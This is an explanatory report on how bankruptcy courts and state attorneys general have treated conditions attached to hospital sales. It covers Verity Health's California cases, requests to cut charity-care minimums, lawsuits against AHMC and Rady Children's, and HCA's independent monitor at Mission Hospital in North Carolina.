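The hospitals belonged to a health system founded by a Catholic order, the Daughters of Charity of St. Vincent de Paul. The for-profit chain Prime Healthcare offered $843 million for the system in 2014 but withdrew in March 2015. In December 2015, Attorney General Kamala Harris approved a deal with the hedge fund BlueMountain Capital Management. BlueMountain would invest in the system and could buy it after three years, according to Word & Brown's *California Attorney General Grants Conditional Approval for Daughters of Charity Hospital Deal* (2015). Until then the hospitals would remain nonprofit.

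The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that Harris's conditions covered building improvements, job security, emergency services and treatment of the poor. O'Connor Hospital in San Jose had 21 conditions and St. Louise Regional Hospital in Gilroy had 22. Both had to provide emergency services for ten years, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge rejects attorney general's attempt to block sale of 2 California hospitals*.

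Healthcare Dive reported that Verity was losing about $175 million a year by summer 2018. On 21 August Verity Health System (2018) asked the attorney general's office to change some of the 2015 terms, and ten days later it filed for bankruptcy.

### Gardens Regional: a hospital that had already closed

Robles had dealt with a similar dispute a year earlier. Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a debtor (the bankrupt company) sell property with a judge's approval, and the judge can free that property from other people's "interests" in it. Buyers usually pay more in these "free and clear" sales because they do not inherit the old owner's problems.

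Gardens Regional, a 137-bed nonprofit hospital near Los Angeles, filed for Chapter 11 in June 2016 and agreed to sell to a for-profit company, Strategic Global Management, for about $19.5 million. The attorney general consented on condition that the buyer each year for six years provide $2.25 million of charity care and about $860,000 of community benefits, and that it take on at least $2.4 million of the hospital's liabilities. Together these terms would have cost about $21 million, more than the purchase price. Gardens had provided only about $500,000 of charity care in 2015. The attorney general refused to relax the terms, the buyer withdrew, and the hospital ran out of money and closed by early February 2017.

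Gardens then sold its lease, suspended licence and equipment for $6.7 million to another company, which planned to open a new hospital in the building. Robles held in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California's *Memorandum of Decision* (2017) that this sale did not need the attorney general's consent, because California's consent law covered nonprofits that ran a "health facility". The law defined that in the present tense as a place operated to treat patients, so a closed hospital did not count. The attorney general warned that other hospitals would close temporarily to escape review. Robles thought this unlikely, because closing had reduced Gardens' value by about $8 million.

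He also ruled that the attorney general's claimed power to impose conditions was an interest in property and that the sale removed it, so no condition bound the new buyer. The attorney general wanted the sale suspended during an appeal, because bankruptcy law protects a good-faith buyer from losing its purchase on appeal unless a court has suspended the sale. Robles refused, and a federal district court dismissed the appeal in January 2018. The dismissal left the ruling in place without endorsing it. By the end of that year, legislators had extended the consent law to hospitals that had closed or suspended their licences.

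### Santa Clara County: conditions on a public buyer

Verity first sold O'Connor and St. Louise. Its bankers contacted more than 170 possible buyers, but only Santa Clara County made an offer, for $235 million. The county could withdraw if the sale was not free of the 2015 conditions. It argued that, as a public body, it could not legally comply with some of them. Attorney General Xavier Becerra agreed in November 2018 not to enforce five conditions, including those on charity care and pensions, but he wanted the county to honour the rest.

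In December, Becerra's office told the court that he "does not object" to the county's purchase, given the changes he had already made to the conditions. At the hearing, his lawyers called this filing "inartfully drafted" and said he did object to losing the conditions. Robles wrote that the parties could not have known that Becerra meant "he did not object except to the extent that he did object", and ruled that Becerra had given up the objection.

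The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California's *Memorandum of Decision Overruling Objections of the California Attorney General* (2018) also gives a broader reason. California's consent law covers sales to for-profit buyers and certain membership organisations, so Becerra had no power to review a sale to a county. The conditions were worded to bind "any and all current and future owners", but Robles held that an attorney general could not extend the office's powers by writing such a clause. Becerra had to identify a state law that transferred the duties to the next owner. He cited the section that lets him enforce conditions "to the fullest extent provided by law", but Robles replied that this left open what the law provided.

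Robles added that a county buyer did not threaten the purpose of the consent law, because counties must provide health care to poor residents. Counties do have that duty, but the conditions had secured particular services in a particular place, and a county can meet its duty without keeping an emergency department open in Gilroy.

Becerra appealed. The county argued that suspending the sale would wreck it and put the hospitals at risk of closing, according to the Los Angeles Times. In January 2019 the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California (2019) refused to suspend the sale, which closed on 28 February without the conditions. Robles cited his own earlier decision in January 2020 without noting any reversal.

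### Strategic Global Management: a ruling for a buyer that never paid

Verity's next buyer was Strategic Global Management, the company that had withdrawn from Gardens. It bid $610 million for St. Francis, St. Vincent, Seton and Seton Coastside, and Robles approved the sale in May 2019. This time the buyer was a for-profit company, so the sale needed Becerra's consent.

The purchase agreement listed the conditions that Strategic Global Management would accept. If Becerra asked for materially different ones, Verity could ask Robles to remove them. In September Becerra consented to the sale on conditions that included keeping St. Francis open for ten years, Seton for six and St. Vincent for five, according to *Conditions on sale of 4 California hospitals endanger deal* in Becker's Hospital Review. Verity's chief executive, Richard Adcock, said the sale would probably collapse unless the court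 stepped in.

Robles ruled on 23 October that the hospitals could be sold free of the additional conditions. Becerra agreed not to appeal as long as Robles signed the exact order that Becerra had negotiated with Verity. But the buyer, Strategic Global Management, then objected to the order and appealed it. According to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California (2020), Verity alleged that the buyer had expected a long appeal by Becerra, which would have let it withdraw or demand a lower price. Verity also alleged that the buyer's chief executive had admitted the company could not raise the money.

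Strategic Global Management missed the court's deadline of 5 December, which meant it could lose its $30 million deposit and owe up to $60 million in damages. Its appeals were still pending in February 2020, but Verity had already cancelled the sale. The extra conditions may have made the purchase harder to finance, but the sale still failed after they were removed, which weakens the argument that they were the main obstacle.

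Verity was losing about $450,000 a day while it waited. In January 2020 it asked to close St. Vincent, which had 23 percent of the system's patients and 60 percent of its operating losses. The nurses' union objected that California requires 90 days' notice before a hospital ends emergency services. Verity planned to shut the emergency department, which received about 83 visits a day, within three days of the order.

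In the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California's *Memorandum of Decision Granting Debtors' Emergency Motion* (2020), Robles allowed St. Vincent to close. A federal statute requires a debtor to run its property according to state law, but he held that it applies only to operating businesses. Once St. Vincent began to close, it was liquidating, and the notice rules no longer applied. Under this reading, any hospital can avoid those rules by starting to close. In 1988, by contrast, a Pennsylvania bankruptcy judge stopped a hospital from closing because it had not given the required notice. But Robles had a practical reason for his ruling, since an announcement in the autumn would have driven away staff and suppliers while Verity still hoped to sell the hospital.

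### St. Francis: the judge withdraws his ruling

Prime, which had withdrawn in 2015, agreed in April 2020 to buy St. Francis alone for more than $350 million. Becerra set 21 conditions, and Verity challenged three of them as too burdensome, according to a summary by the American Bankruptcy Institute. The three concerned charity care, community benefits and an affiliation agreement that Prime would have had to maintain. Robles ruled for Verity, and on 12 August he entered an order freeing the sale from all three.

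Becerra and Prime reached a settlement the next day. Prime agreed to provide $9.35 million of charity care and about $1.6 million of community benefits in each of six fiscal years, as NASCO's *California AG announces settlement with Verity and Prime* reported. The total is nearly $66 million. Becerra dropped the affiliation agreement, and Prime could use grant money for all the community benefits.

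The settlement, Verity Health System's *Stipulation Resolving Debtors' Emergency Motion for the Entry of an Order*, required Robles to vacate (cancel) his ruling. The replacement order treated the disputed conditions as an interest in property "solely and exclusively" for this sale, and Becerra did not concede that they were one. Everyone gave up the right to appeal. Becerra could still enforce the other conditions in state court.

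Prime had won in court but still had reason to settle. The parties said the settlement was essential to make the sale final and satisfy Prime's lenders. An attorney general who loses before a bankruptcy judge can still have some leverage, because an appeal worries lenders.

### Seton: a buyer that accepted the conditions

AHMC Healthcare, another for-profit chain, bought Seton Medical Center and Seton Coastside for $40 million in 2020. It agreed to keep both running as acute care hospitals, with specified services, until 13 December 2025. The ten-year term from the 2015 deal ended at about the same time, so for these hospitals the original term survived the bankruptcy.

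The state and AHMC dispute whether AHMC kept its promise. The state sued in October 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Sues Hospital Owner for Scaling Back Services* (2024). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Specific Performance, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that AHMC closed Seton Coastside's emergency department that April and ended emergency heart-attack care at Seton Medical Center. AHMC blamed storm damage, and the state health department had approved a temporary closure for repairs. The attorney general, now Rob Bonta, replied that state building inspectors had found the damage structurally minor and that AHMC never told the health department about the conditions. He asked for an order to comply and for penalties of up to $2,500 per violation under a general business law, which fills a gap in the hospital-sale law.

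On 9 December 2025, four days before the promise expired, San Mateo County's supervisors considered asking Bonta to include terms on Seton Coastside in any settlement, Coastside Buzz reported. By then, an order to comply could have secured at most a few days of the original term.

Conditions agreed in a bankruptcy can also be too loose to enforce. When a buyer came forward for the bankrupt hospital in Madera, California, the attorney general's terms listed services such as an emergency department. But they left the final choice of services to the buyer "in its sole discretion", according to an objection by the Madera Coalition for Community Justice (2024).

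### Is a duty to run an emergency department an interest in property?

The Bankruptcy Code does not define "interest in property". A lien, such as a lender's claim on a building, clearly qualifies. Robles relied on courts that had also included duties that are "connected to, or arise from, the property being sold". One appeals court had let buyers of coal companies' assets escape payments for retired miners' health care. Another panel had let a buyer escape the high unemployment-tax rate that the seller had incurred by dismissing workers.

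Robles reasoned that hospital conditions are similar because they attach to whoever owns the hospital, cost money, and set service levels based on what the previous owner provided. This reasoning works fairly well for a fixed sum of charity care. It is less convincing for a requirement to keep an emergency department, because the owner does not owe anyone a payment. That condition regulates how the owner runs the hospital from day to day, much as a licence does, and a buyer in bankruptcy cannot ignore licensing rules.

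Even if a condition is an interest, the judge needs one of five grounds in section 363(f) to remove it:

1. law outside bankruptcy permits a sale free of the interest;
2. whoever holds the interest consents;
3. the interest is a lien and the price exceeds the value of all liens on the property;
4. there is a genuine dispute about whether the interest is valid;
5. a court could make the holder accept money instead.

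Robles used the first ground in both Gardens and Santa Clara, so those decisions rest as much on California's statute as on federal law. A state that clearly made conditions binding on all later owners, including public ones, would have a much stronger case. *AB 2036 Seeks to Rectify a Loophole in California AG Merger Oversight*, from The Source on Healthcare Price and Competition, points out that the limits Robles found in California's law could also apply outside bankruptcy.

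### Extra protection when the debtor is a nonprofit

In 2005 Congress added two limits on what nonprofits can do with their property in bankruptcy. Under section 363(d)(1), a nonprofit debtor can sell property only as state law on transfers by nonprofits permits. Under section 541(f), a tax-exempt charity can transfer property to any other kind of organisation only under the conditions that would have applied without a bankruptcy.

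These rules did not help the attorney general in Gardens or Santa Clara, because Robles held that state law did not require his consent to either sale. The sales to Strategic Global Management and Prime are harder to justify, because both needed consent and Becerra gave it only with conditions. If a judge removes the conditions, it is hard to see how the sale still has the consent that state law requires.

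Verity argued in response that, at St. Francis, Becerra had abused his discretion under California law, so state law itself did not support the three conditions. The argument is coherent, but it meant that a federal bankruptcy judge was reviewing a state official's decision, which a state court would ordinarily do. Robles vacated his St. Francis ruling, so it cannot serve as precedent. His other decisions do not bind other judges, although they can persuade them.

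### Lawsuits, contracts and money claims

The sale is only one way a condition can end. Three other parts of bankruptcy law affect any duty the old owner still has.

Section 362(b)(4) makes an exception to the automatic pause on lawsuits for a government body enforcing its police or regulatory power, including to protect public health. An attorney general can therefore usually ask a state court to order a bankrupt hospital to obey a condition. When deciding whether the exception applies, courts look at whether the government is protecting the public or its own finances. A conversion foundation is not a government body, so the pause would stop a suit like the one in Kansas City. An attorney general suing under a contract, such as Steward's enforcement agreement, would probably face the argument that the state was only another creditor.

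The exception also does not block a sale. The National Law Review reported that Becerra argued he needed the Santa Clara sale suspended to protect his policing and regulatory powers. He still failed to keep the conditions in place.

Section 365 lets a debtor reject a contract if both sides still have substantial duties to perform. Rejection counts as a breach, and the other side gets a claim for damages, usually paid at a few cents on the dollar. The debtor cannot reject an attorney general's approval decision, because it is not a contract. Years after a hospital sale closes, the seller has usually done everything it promised, so the purchase agreement may also fall outside section 365. Even then, the debtor can stop performing, and the seller is still left with a claim for damages.

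The Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Ohio v. Kovacs* governs when an order to do something also becomes a claim for money. Ohio had ordered William Kovacs to clean up a hazardous waste site. When he did not, a state court appointed a receiver, who took control of the site and of Kovacs's assets. Kovacs then filed for personal bankruptcy. The Court held that his duty had become a debt that bankruptcy could wipe out, because he could no longer do the work himself and the state wanted only his money. It stressed that whoever held the site still had to obey environmental law.

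Later courts have mostly asked whether the state could have accepted payment instead of performance. A duty does not become a debt just because compliance costs millions. HCA's promise in Kansas City to pay any shortfall in its investment would clearly be a money claim, but a condition to keep an emergency department open probably would not be if the only way to enforce it were an order to keep the department open.

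### When the debtor is a for-profit company

Steward and Prospect were for-profit companies when they filed for bankruptcy, so sections 363(d)(1) and 541(f) did not apply to their own hospital assets. A for-profit debtor can use any of the five grounds for a free and clear sale without first complying with the special rules for charities.

State law often makes conditions harder to enforce. California's consent law covers only nonprofit sellers, so the state would have to prove that the original condition binds the new owner directly. Becerra lost that argument in Santa Clara. Rhode Island's broader law avoids this problem.

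A new owner in any state still needs a hospital licence. The health department can require safe staffing and equipment whatever the bankruptcy judge decides about the earlier conditions. Those requirements can keep an existing emergency department safe, but they generally do not force a company to open one.

### One emergency department in two bankruptcies

Suppose California's attorney general approves a hospital deal in 2015 on condition that the owner keeps the emergency department open for ten years. The department loses $6 million a year, and the owner goes bankrupt after three years, with seven years of the condition left. In one version the owner is a nonprofit, like Verity, and in the other it is a company that bought the hospital from a charity in 2015. The table assumes that the judge follows Robles's approach.

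| What happens next | Nonprofit owner | For-profit owner |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital keeps running | The attorney general can ask a state court to enforce the condition | The same |
| A for-profit company buys it | The sale needs consent, so the attorney general can ask for the condition again, but the judge may remove it if the buyer has not accepted it | The sale needs no consent, and the condition binds the buyer only if it agrees or state law makes the duty pass to later owners |
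| A county buys it | The condition ends unless the county accepts it | The same |
| The cash runs out and no buyer appears | The judge can let the department close within days | The same |

In both versions, the state loses most if it waits for a breach. If the promise was also in a purchase agreement, the seller or its foundation could claim damages. Suppose a judge valued the claim at $42 million, the full cost of the remaining seven years, and ordinary creditors received five cents on the dollar. The foundation would get $2.1 million, enough to cover the emergency department's losses for about four months.

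If the duty exists only in the attorney general's approval, it may not be a money claim. Under *Kovacs*, it would then remain the old owner's duty, but the old owner would no longer have a hospital in which to perform it.

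## California hospitals that asked to change or end their conditions

A solvent owner can lawfully get out of a California condition only by waiting for its term to end or by asking the attorney general to amend it. It can also break the condition and hope nobody enforces it. Between 2016 and 2018, the attorney general's office refused at least six requests from hospitals to reduce the charity care they owed. In 2019 it let a San Francisco hospital close a spine centre. It has since sued two hospital owners that cut services without asking.

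### How long the conditions last

Under the California Code of Regulations' *Attorney General Review of Proposals to Transfer Health Facilities*, the attorney general's policy is to require a general hospital that changes hands to provide charity care and maintain existing essential services for at least five years. The office can depart from this policy, and the conditions usually last five to ten years.

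The terms can vary a lot within one deal. In January 2019 the office approved the sale of Parkview, a 193-bed nonprofit hospital in Riverside, to AHMC, the for-profit chain that bought Seton a year later. The California Attorney General's Office's *Proposed Sale of Parkview Community Hospital Medical Center to AHMC Healthcare* (2019) contains these terms, among others:

| Obligation | Term |
|---|---|
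| Run an acute care hospital with a 24-hour emergency department | 10 years |
| Notify the attorney general 60 days before any resale | 10 years |
| Send yearly compliance reports | 10 years |
| Provide a minimum of charity care and community benefits | 6 fiscal years |
| Keep maternity, intensive care and stroke services | 5 years |
| Stay in Medicare and Medi-Cal | 5 years |

If counted from 2019, these conditions protected the maternity unit until 2024 and protect the emergency department until 2029. AHMC must give notice of a resale but doesn't need consent. The conditions are written to bind every future owner, though Judge Robles had ruled a few weeks earlier, in the Santa Clara case, that such a clause could not extend the attorney general's powers.

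Parkview's yearly reports get slightly more scrutiny than HCA's did in Kansas City. A community board must approve each report, and the board's president and the hospital's chief executive must both certify it. But the hospital chooses the board's members, who include the chief executive.

### Parkview's charity-care formula

In the first fiscal year, AHMC must provide charity care that costs Parkview at least $948,586. The minimum rises each year with consumer prices in the Riverside area and stays the same if prices fall. If inflation were 3 percent a year, the minimum would be $977,044 in the second year, $1,006,355 in the third and $1,099,671 in the sixth. The six-year total would be about $6.1 million.

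If the hospital falls short, AHMC must pay the difference to one or more tax-exempt organisations that provide health care to people in the hospital's area. If Parkview provided $1.2 million of charity care in the second year and $800,000 in the third, AHMC would owe $206,355 for the third year, even though the two-year total exceeded the combined minimum of $1.98 million. The clause does not provide for carrying a surplus forward, whereas HCA could carry forward surplus capital spending.

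This clause is much better than HCA's charity-care promise, which had no inflation adjustment and no formula for a shortfall. The attorney general can calculate the shortfall with one subtraction, and the money stays in local health care. But the adjustment follows general prices, so the minimum could still lose value if medical costs rise faster. The clause also sets no deadline for the payment, while a similar clause on community benefits allows six months after the fiscal year ends.

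### Asking for an amendment

Either party to the original deal, or its successor, can ask for an amendment under section 999.5(h) of title 11 of the state regulations. The only permitted ground is a change in circumstances that "could not have reasonably been foreseen" when the attorney general approved the deal, so the expense of meeting a condition is not enough by itself.

The applicant has to describe:

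- each change it wants;
- the new circumstances that make the change necessary;
- how the change fits with the original approval;
- what it has done to avoid needing the change.

The attorney general must give public notice of a hospital's request and hold a meeting if anyone asks for one within seven days. The office must decide within 90 days of a complete application. If the request concerns services or charity care, the attorney general must consider how the change would affect local access to care. The office can hire consultants at the applicant's expense. In 2016, for example, the health care company Vizient examined a request from Mission Community Hospital in Los Angeles and checked whether nearby hospitals showed similar trends in charity care.

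Patients and advocacy groups can take part when a hospital asks to change or end its conditions, although they usually cannot sue over a breach. At a 2018 meeting, Derias-Tyehimba (2018) of the Greenlining Institute, a racial and economic justice group, opposed requests from Mission and USC Verdugo Hills Hospital. She said the institute would oppose all such requests in the state. The California Hospital Association wrote to the attorney general on behalf of 32 hospitals that wanted "flexibility", according to the local website Do Good LA.

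Section 999.5(h) provides no appeal. Under Parkview's conditions, the parties are also considered to have waived any right to seek relief in court over the conditions once the sale closes. A court might still hear a claim that the attorney general had ignored the regulation, but the waiver would make the case harder.

### Charity care after Medicaid expansion

California expanded Medi-Cal in 2014 under the Affordable Care Act, the federal health insurance law of 2010. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *California AG orders 3 hospitals to pay millions to meet charity care* that the state's uninsured rate fell from 17 percent in 2013 to 6.8 percent in 2017. Fewer patients needed free treatment, but the hospitals' minimums were based on what they had provided before the expansion and kept rising with inflation.

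Four hospitals asked for reductions in early 2018. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 California hospitals ask AG to reduce charity care requirements*, Mission, Verdugo Hills and PIH Health Hospital in Downey wanted to cut theirs by about half. Emanuel Medical Center in Turlock wanted a 79 percent cut. On 13 April, Attorney General Xavier Becerra's office refused three of the requests and demanded the missing money:

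| Hospital and fiscal year | Required | Provided | Owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission, 2016 | $2,424,236 | $770,277 | $1,653,959 |
| Verdugo Hills, 2017 | $2,073,564 | $421,518 | $1,652,046 |
| Emanuel, 2016 | About $3.3 million | About $1.4 million | About $1.9 million |

The exact figures come from two letters by Cordero (2018), *Mission Community Hospital's Request to Amend Condition XI* and *USC Verdugo Hills Hospital's Request For Modification of Condition VII*. Emanuel's payment comes from the Los Angeles Times' *California hospitals must cough up millions to meet charity care obligations* (2018), and the amount Emanuel provided is the difference between the other two figures. The University of Southern California, which owns Verdugo Hills, did not receive more lenient treatment for being a nonprofit buyer.

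The need for charity care had fallen, as the hospitals said, but that explains only part of their shortfalls. If need had fallen as fast as the statewide uninsured rate, it would have been about 40 percent of its earlier level. Mission provided 32 percent of its minimum and Verdugo Hills 20 percent. Even if Becerra had halved their minimums, both would still have owed hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison with the statewide rate is rough because the uninsured rate near each hospital may have fallen faster or slower.

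Cordero's letters give no reasons for the refusals. One possible reason under the regulation is that Congress had passed the Affordable Care Act before any of the three hospitals received its conditions. Mission's conditions date from September 2010, Verdugo Hills's from July 2013, and Emanuel's from 10 January 2014, nine days after the Medi-Cal expansion began. The hospitals could have argued that nobody foresaw how far the uninsured rate would fall, but they could hardly have argued that nobody foresaw the expansion.

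Jen Flory of the Western Center on Law and Poverty, an advocacy group, gave another reason to keep the minimums. She said that many insured people still could not afford their deductibles and that hospitals could do more to find patients who needed help. Her point is fair, but how much of that help counts towards a minimum depends on how that minimum defines charity care. Parkview's clause, for example, limits free care to uninsured patients who are ineligible for coverage.

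Kamala Harris's office had already refused one request from Mission, in November 2016 (California Attorney General's Office, *Mission Community Hospital's Request to Amend Condition XI*, 2016), and one from Emanuel the next month. The state also denied a request from Saint Agnes Medical Center in Fresno to lower its charity care minimum from $7 million to less than $5 million (Becker's Hospital Review, *Calif. denies Saint Agnes Medical Center's request to lower charity care minimum*).

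The hospitals that asked again and lost paid legal and consultants' fees, but otherwise owed no more than if they had complied on time. Cordero told Mission and Verdugo Hills to pay the shortfall and prove by 30 June 2018 that they had done so. She added no interest or penalty, although Mission's shortfall was from 2016.

### A request that succeeded

In December 2019 the office let St. Mary's Medical Center in San Francisco, which belonged to the nonprofit Dignity Health, close its Spine Center. The condition protecting the center was 13 months old. The letter, *St. Mary's Medical Center's Request for Modification of Condition VII(c)* (Horwitz, 2019), does not explain what had changed in that time. It left all the other conditions in place.

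Three months earlier, while trying to sell four hospitals to Strategic Global Management, Verity asked the California Attorney General's Office to drop the requirement to keep cancer care at St. Francis, St. Vincent and Seton, and to give the buyer credit for money Verity had already invested. The office refused part of the request and issued new conditions (California Attorney General's Office, 2019). Verity later fought the St. Francis conditions in the bankruptcy court, where it did not have to show an unforeseeable change.

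### What California law says about enforcement

The California Legislature strengthened the attorney general's enforcement powers with *AB-651 Nonprofit health facilities* (2017). Governor Jerry Brown signed the bill on 14 October 2017, and it took effect on 1 January 2018. It added section 5926 to the Corporations Code, which gives the attorney general the right to specific performance and other court remedies. It covers conditions on sales to for-profit and nonprofit buyers.

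The regulation repeats these powers and says the attorney general "shall monitor compliance". It also requires the office to make compliance documents public, with exceptions for privileged material. Like the statute, it sets no fine for breaking a condition.

The California Attorney General's Office still uses conditions. On 2 October 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta conditionally approved the sale of a 52-bed nonprofit nursing home to a for-profit chain (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Conditionally Approves Sale of St. Elizabeth Care Center*, 2026).

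### Owners that did not ask

According to the California Attorney General, AHMC never applied for an amendment at Seton Coastside, where it blamed storm damage for the closure of the emergency department in April 2024. AHMC had a plausible reason to apply, since a storm is much harder to foresee than the effects of an existing law. But the complaint also alleges that much of the work was deferred maintenance and cosmetic improvement, which would not have met the test for an amendment.

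AHMC was also slow to report cuts at Seton Medical Center. The hospital's stroke certification lapsed in spring 2023, but its administrator did not tell the attorney general until September. He blamed unreliable lifts and the loss of the hospital's neurologists. AHMC reported the suspension of four intensive care beds about eighteen months late. Bonta sued in October 2024, more than a year after learning that the stroke certification had lapsed.

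Delays like these can use up much of a five-year term. Bonta therefore asked the court to toll the conditions, meaning to extend them to make up for the time AHMC was out of compliance. The emergency department was closed for the last twenty months of the original term, so tolling could add about twenty months. He also asked the court to make AHMC give up any profits it made by not providing the required services. If the court grants both requests, AHMC will have saved much less by breaking the conditions.

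San Mateo County lent AHMC $10 million for earthquake upgrades in 2021 and agreed to forgive the loan only if AHMC complied with the attorney general's conditions. According to a county staff report reprinted in Coastside Buzz's *AHMC Seton Healthcare Explains Coastside Clinic Opening Delays*, the county can demand repayment if AHMC fails to meet its obligations through 2027. The $10 million equals what the state could collect for 4,000 violations at $2,500 each.

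The county's supervisors were divided over whether AHMC was to blame. In December 2025 they voted three to one, with one abstention, to ask Bonta for tougher settlement terms. David Canepa, who voted against, said there was no evidence that AHMC had caused the delay, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. AHMC's lawyer also denied that the company had caused the closure.

Bonta's other lawsuit is against a nonprofit, Rady Children's Health. In November 2024 he approved a merger between children's hospitals in San Diego and Orange County on condition that they keep their specialty services, including gender-affirming care, through 2034. On 20 January 2026 Rady said it would end that care for patients under 19 on 6 February. The decision affected about 1,450 patients, according to *Attorney General Bonta Sues Rady Children's Health for Illegally Ending Gender-Affirming Care* (California Attorney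 General's Office). Rady had not notified Bonta or obtained his approval. He sued ten days after the announcement and asked for an injunction to restore the care.

De Marco (2026) reports in *California AG sues Rady Children's over decision to end gender-affirming care program* that Rady feared proposed federal action would cost it Medicare and Medicaid funding. A lawyer at the Transgender Law Center replied that the federal government had so far issued only subpoenas and threats. If the funding cuts happened, a hospital might be unable to keep both the service and its place in Medicare, which California conditions often also require. That would be a serious argument for an amendment, although Bonta could answer that the risk was foreseeable in November 2024.

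### How easily should conditions change?

The best argument for flexibility is that a hospital's circumstances can change a lot in ten years. A department may lose its patients to a better one nearby, and the money spent keeping it open could pay for something more useful. A strict condition can also prevent a rescue, as it seems to have done at Gardens Regional. Nonprofit Quarterly (2018) made a similar point about mergers but doubted that the 2018 payments would bankrupt any of the three hospitals.

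Buyers bid more if they expect to escape their promises. Suppose a condition costs $1 million a year for six years, and one bidder thinks it has an even chance of getting the last four years waived. Its expected cost is $4 million instead of $6 million, so it can offer $2 million more than a bidder that intends to comply in full. The charity will be tempted to accept the higher offer. If the attorney general later grants the waiver, patients lose $4 million of care, while the seller gains only $2 million, which may go to its creditors.

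Strict conditions do not always drive buyers away. Prime dropped its offer for the Daughters of Charity hospitals in 2015 and then sued to limit the attorney general's power to set conditions, according to California Healthline's *Suit Aims To Limit Calif. AG's Power Over Not-for-Profit Hospital Sales*. BlueMountain accepted similar conditions that December, though Nonprofit Quarterly (2015) cautioned that the deals were hard to compare because Prime had offered to buy the hospitals outright.

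Hospitals have a stronger case for changing a condition that requires them to keep a service open than one that requires charity care. A hospital that must keep an unnecessary department open wastes staff and space. A charity-care minimum with a shortfall payment already adapts to falling need, because the hospital can pay a local clinic if too few of its own patients qualify. The payment can still hurt a financially weak hospital, because it must pay the clinic the full amount in cash, while treating another patient in a half-empty ward would add little to its costs. If a hospital is close to insolvency, the attorney general could spread the payments over several years without reducing the total.

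## Mission Hospital in North Carolina: an independent monitor and a dispute over wording

In 2019 HCA bought Mission Health, a nonprofit hospital system in western North Carolina, for $1.5 billion. It promised not to discontinue emergency and cancer care at the main hospital, in Asheville, for ten years. An independent monitor has reported possible breaches for every year since 2023, and the attorney general sued in December 2023. By November 2026 the case had not gone to trial, and no court had decided whether HCA must provide adequate services or merely avoid eliminating them.

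### The sale and the list of services

Mission Health owned Mission Hospital and five smaller hospitals. North Carolina law gave Attorney General Josh Stein only a limited review of the sale. A charity must give the attorney general 30 days' notice before it sells most of its property, and the attorney general can take another 30 days to review the deal. But Stein's spokeswoman told Carolina Public Press that sellers and buyers usually change a deal when the office objects.

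Stein approved the sale in January 2019. According to Carolina Public Press, his terms included these:

- HCA would keep the five smaller hospitals for ten years instead of five.
- It would build a replacement hospital in Franklin and a 120-bed behavioural health hospital in Asheville.
- It would have less room to cite economic conditions as a reason for an exception.
- An independent monitor would review compliance.

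The proceeds went to a new foundation, the Dogwood Health Trust, which can enforce HCA's promises about services.

Stein did not change the promise about Mission Hospital itself. The North Carolina Business Court's *Jackson v. HCA Mgmt. Servs., LP* (2026) quotes it from the purchase agreement. For ten years HCA "shall not discontinue the provision of" the services on an attached list, unless an advisory board consents or an event outside HCA's control makes a service impossible or commercially unreasonable. The board has four members from each side. The list includes cancer care, such as surgery, radiation and chemotherapy, as well as emergency and trauma care "generally consistent with the current Level II Trauma Program". Level II is the second-highest grade of trauma centre.

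The duty continues after January 2029 but is weaker, because HCA can then end a service if it lacks the qualified doctors or staff to provide it. Some other promises were much shorter. Asheville Watchdog's *Mission Tries to Retain Beds It Gave up* explains that HCA had to keep long-term acute care for only two years, so it did not break its promise when it later closed Asheville Specialty Hospital.

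### How the monitor works

Dogwood chooses the monitor and pays all its fees, so the monitor doesn't depend on HCA for its income. In Massachusetts and Rhode Island, the hospital owner paid the monitor. HCA can still block a candidate, because both it and the attorney general must consent to the choice. At least one senior member of the monitor's team must have 12 years of hospital management experience and must never have worked for HCA or Mission.

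Affiliated Monitors' *Monitoring Report For Fifth Annual Compliance Review Cycle* (2024) describes these rules and the yearly schedule. HCA sends a compliance report by 30 April. Dogwood then has 90 days to tell the attorney general whether it intends to notify HCA of a possible breach, so the monitor has to finish its review within that time. Dogwood can tour the hospitals and take the monitor along. HCA also needs the consent of both the monitor and a local advisory board to end protected services at the smaller hospitals.

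The review starts with HCA's own report. Mountain Xpress' *HCA hands itself a clean bill of health for Mission sale agreement* found that the report for 2023 used almost the same language as earlier ones, repeating the contract's wording and saying that HCA "did not discontinue" the listed services.

Dogwood's first monitor was Gibbins Advisors. In late 2023 an HCA spokeswoman said the monitor had confirmed compliance every year since the sale, according to McGraw Hill's *NC Attorney General Criticizes HCA over Patient Care* (2023). Affiliated Monitors, a Boston firm, took over in April 2024.

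Affiliated Monitors had trouble getting information. Dogwood had sent HCA a first list of questions on 5 March, and HCA answered on 24 May, more than eleven weeks later. A footer on every page described the answers as for discussion only and subject to change. HCA removed the footer after the monitor queried it. HCA's regional president offered to suggest employees for interviews but never named any. The monitor then sent its own list of names, and HCA arranged one interview, about charity care. The monitor finished its report seven weeks after receiving HCA's answers.

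A year later the monitor said that delays and secrecy had seriously undermined accountability, Carolina Public Press reported. Gerald Coyne, who leads the monitoring team, said HCA had simply declined to produce some material, but that his team had found ways around this (Clifford, 2026). HCA replied that it had provided every document the monitor requested (Clifford, 2026). HCA also resisted a formal investigative demand that Attorney General Stein sent in 2023. Its lawyers called it "legally improper and unenforceable", according to Asheville Watchdog's *HCA lawyers blast AG's investigative demand as legally improper*.

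The monitor can report only "potential" noncompliance. Dogwood decides whether to send HCA a formal notice, and the two then try to agree on a solution. If they fail, Dogwood can sue. Its lawyer, Rachel Ryan, told Mountain Xpress that the agreement's only remedy was specific performance, with no monetary penalties. HCA therefore risks little by waiting for a lawsuit, apart from legal costs and bad publicity.

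### The monitor and the federal inspectors

Inspectors working for the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, have also examined the hospital. Their most serious finding is "immediate jeopardy", which means a hospital's failings have put patients at risk of serious injury or death. The table compares the monitor's results with the main federal findings.

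| Year reviewed | Independent monitor | Federal inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | Compliance every year, according to HCA | Later criticised incidents from 2022 |
| 2023 | Three possible breaches: staff reductions in emergency and cancer care, standing in Medicare, and a change to the charity care policy | Immediate jeopardy from 19 December |
| 2024 | Three possible breaches, with emergency and cancer care still unresolved | Immediate jeopardy until 11 June |
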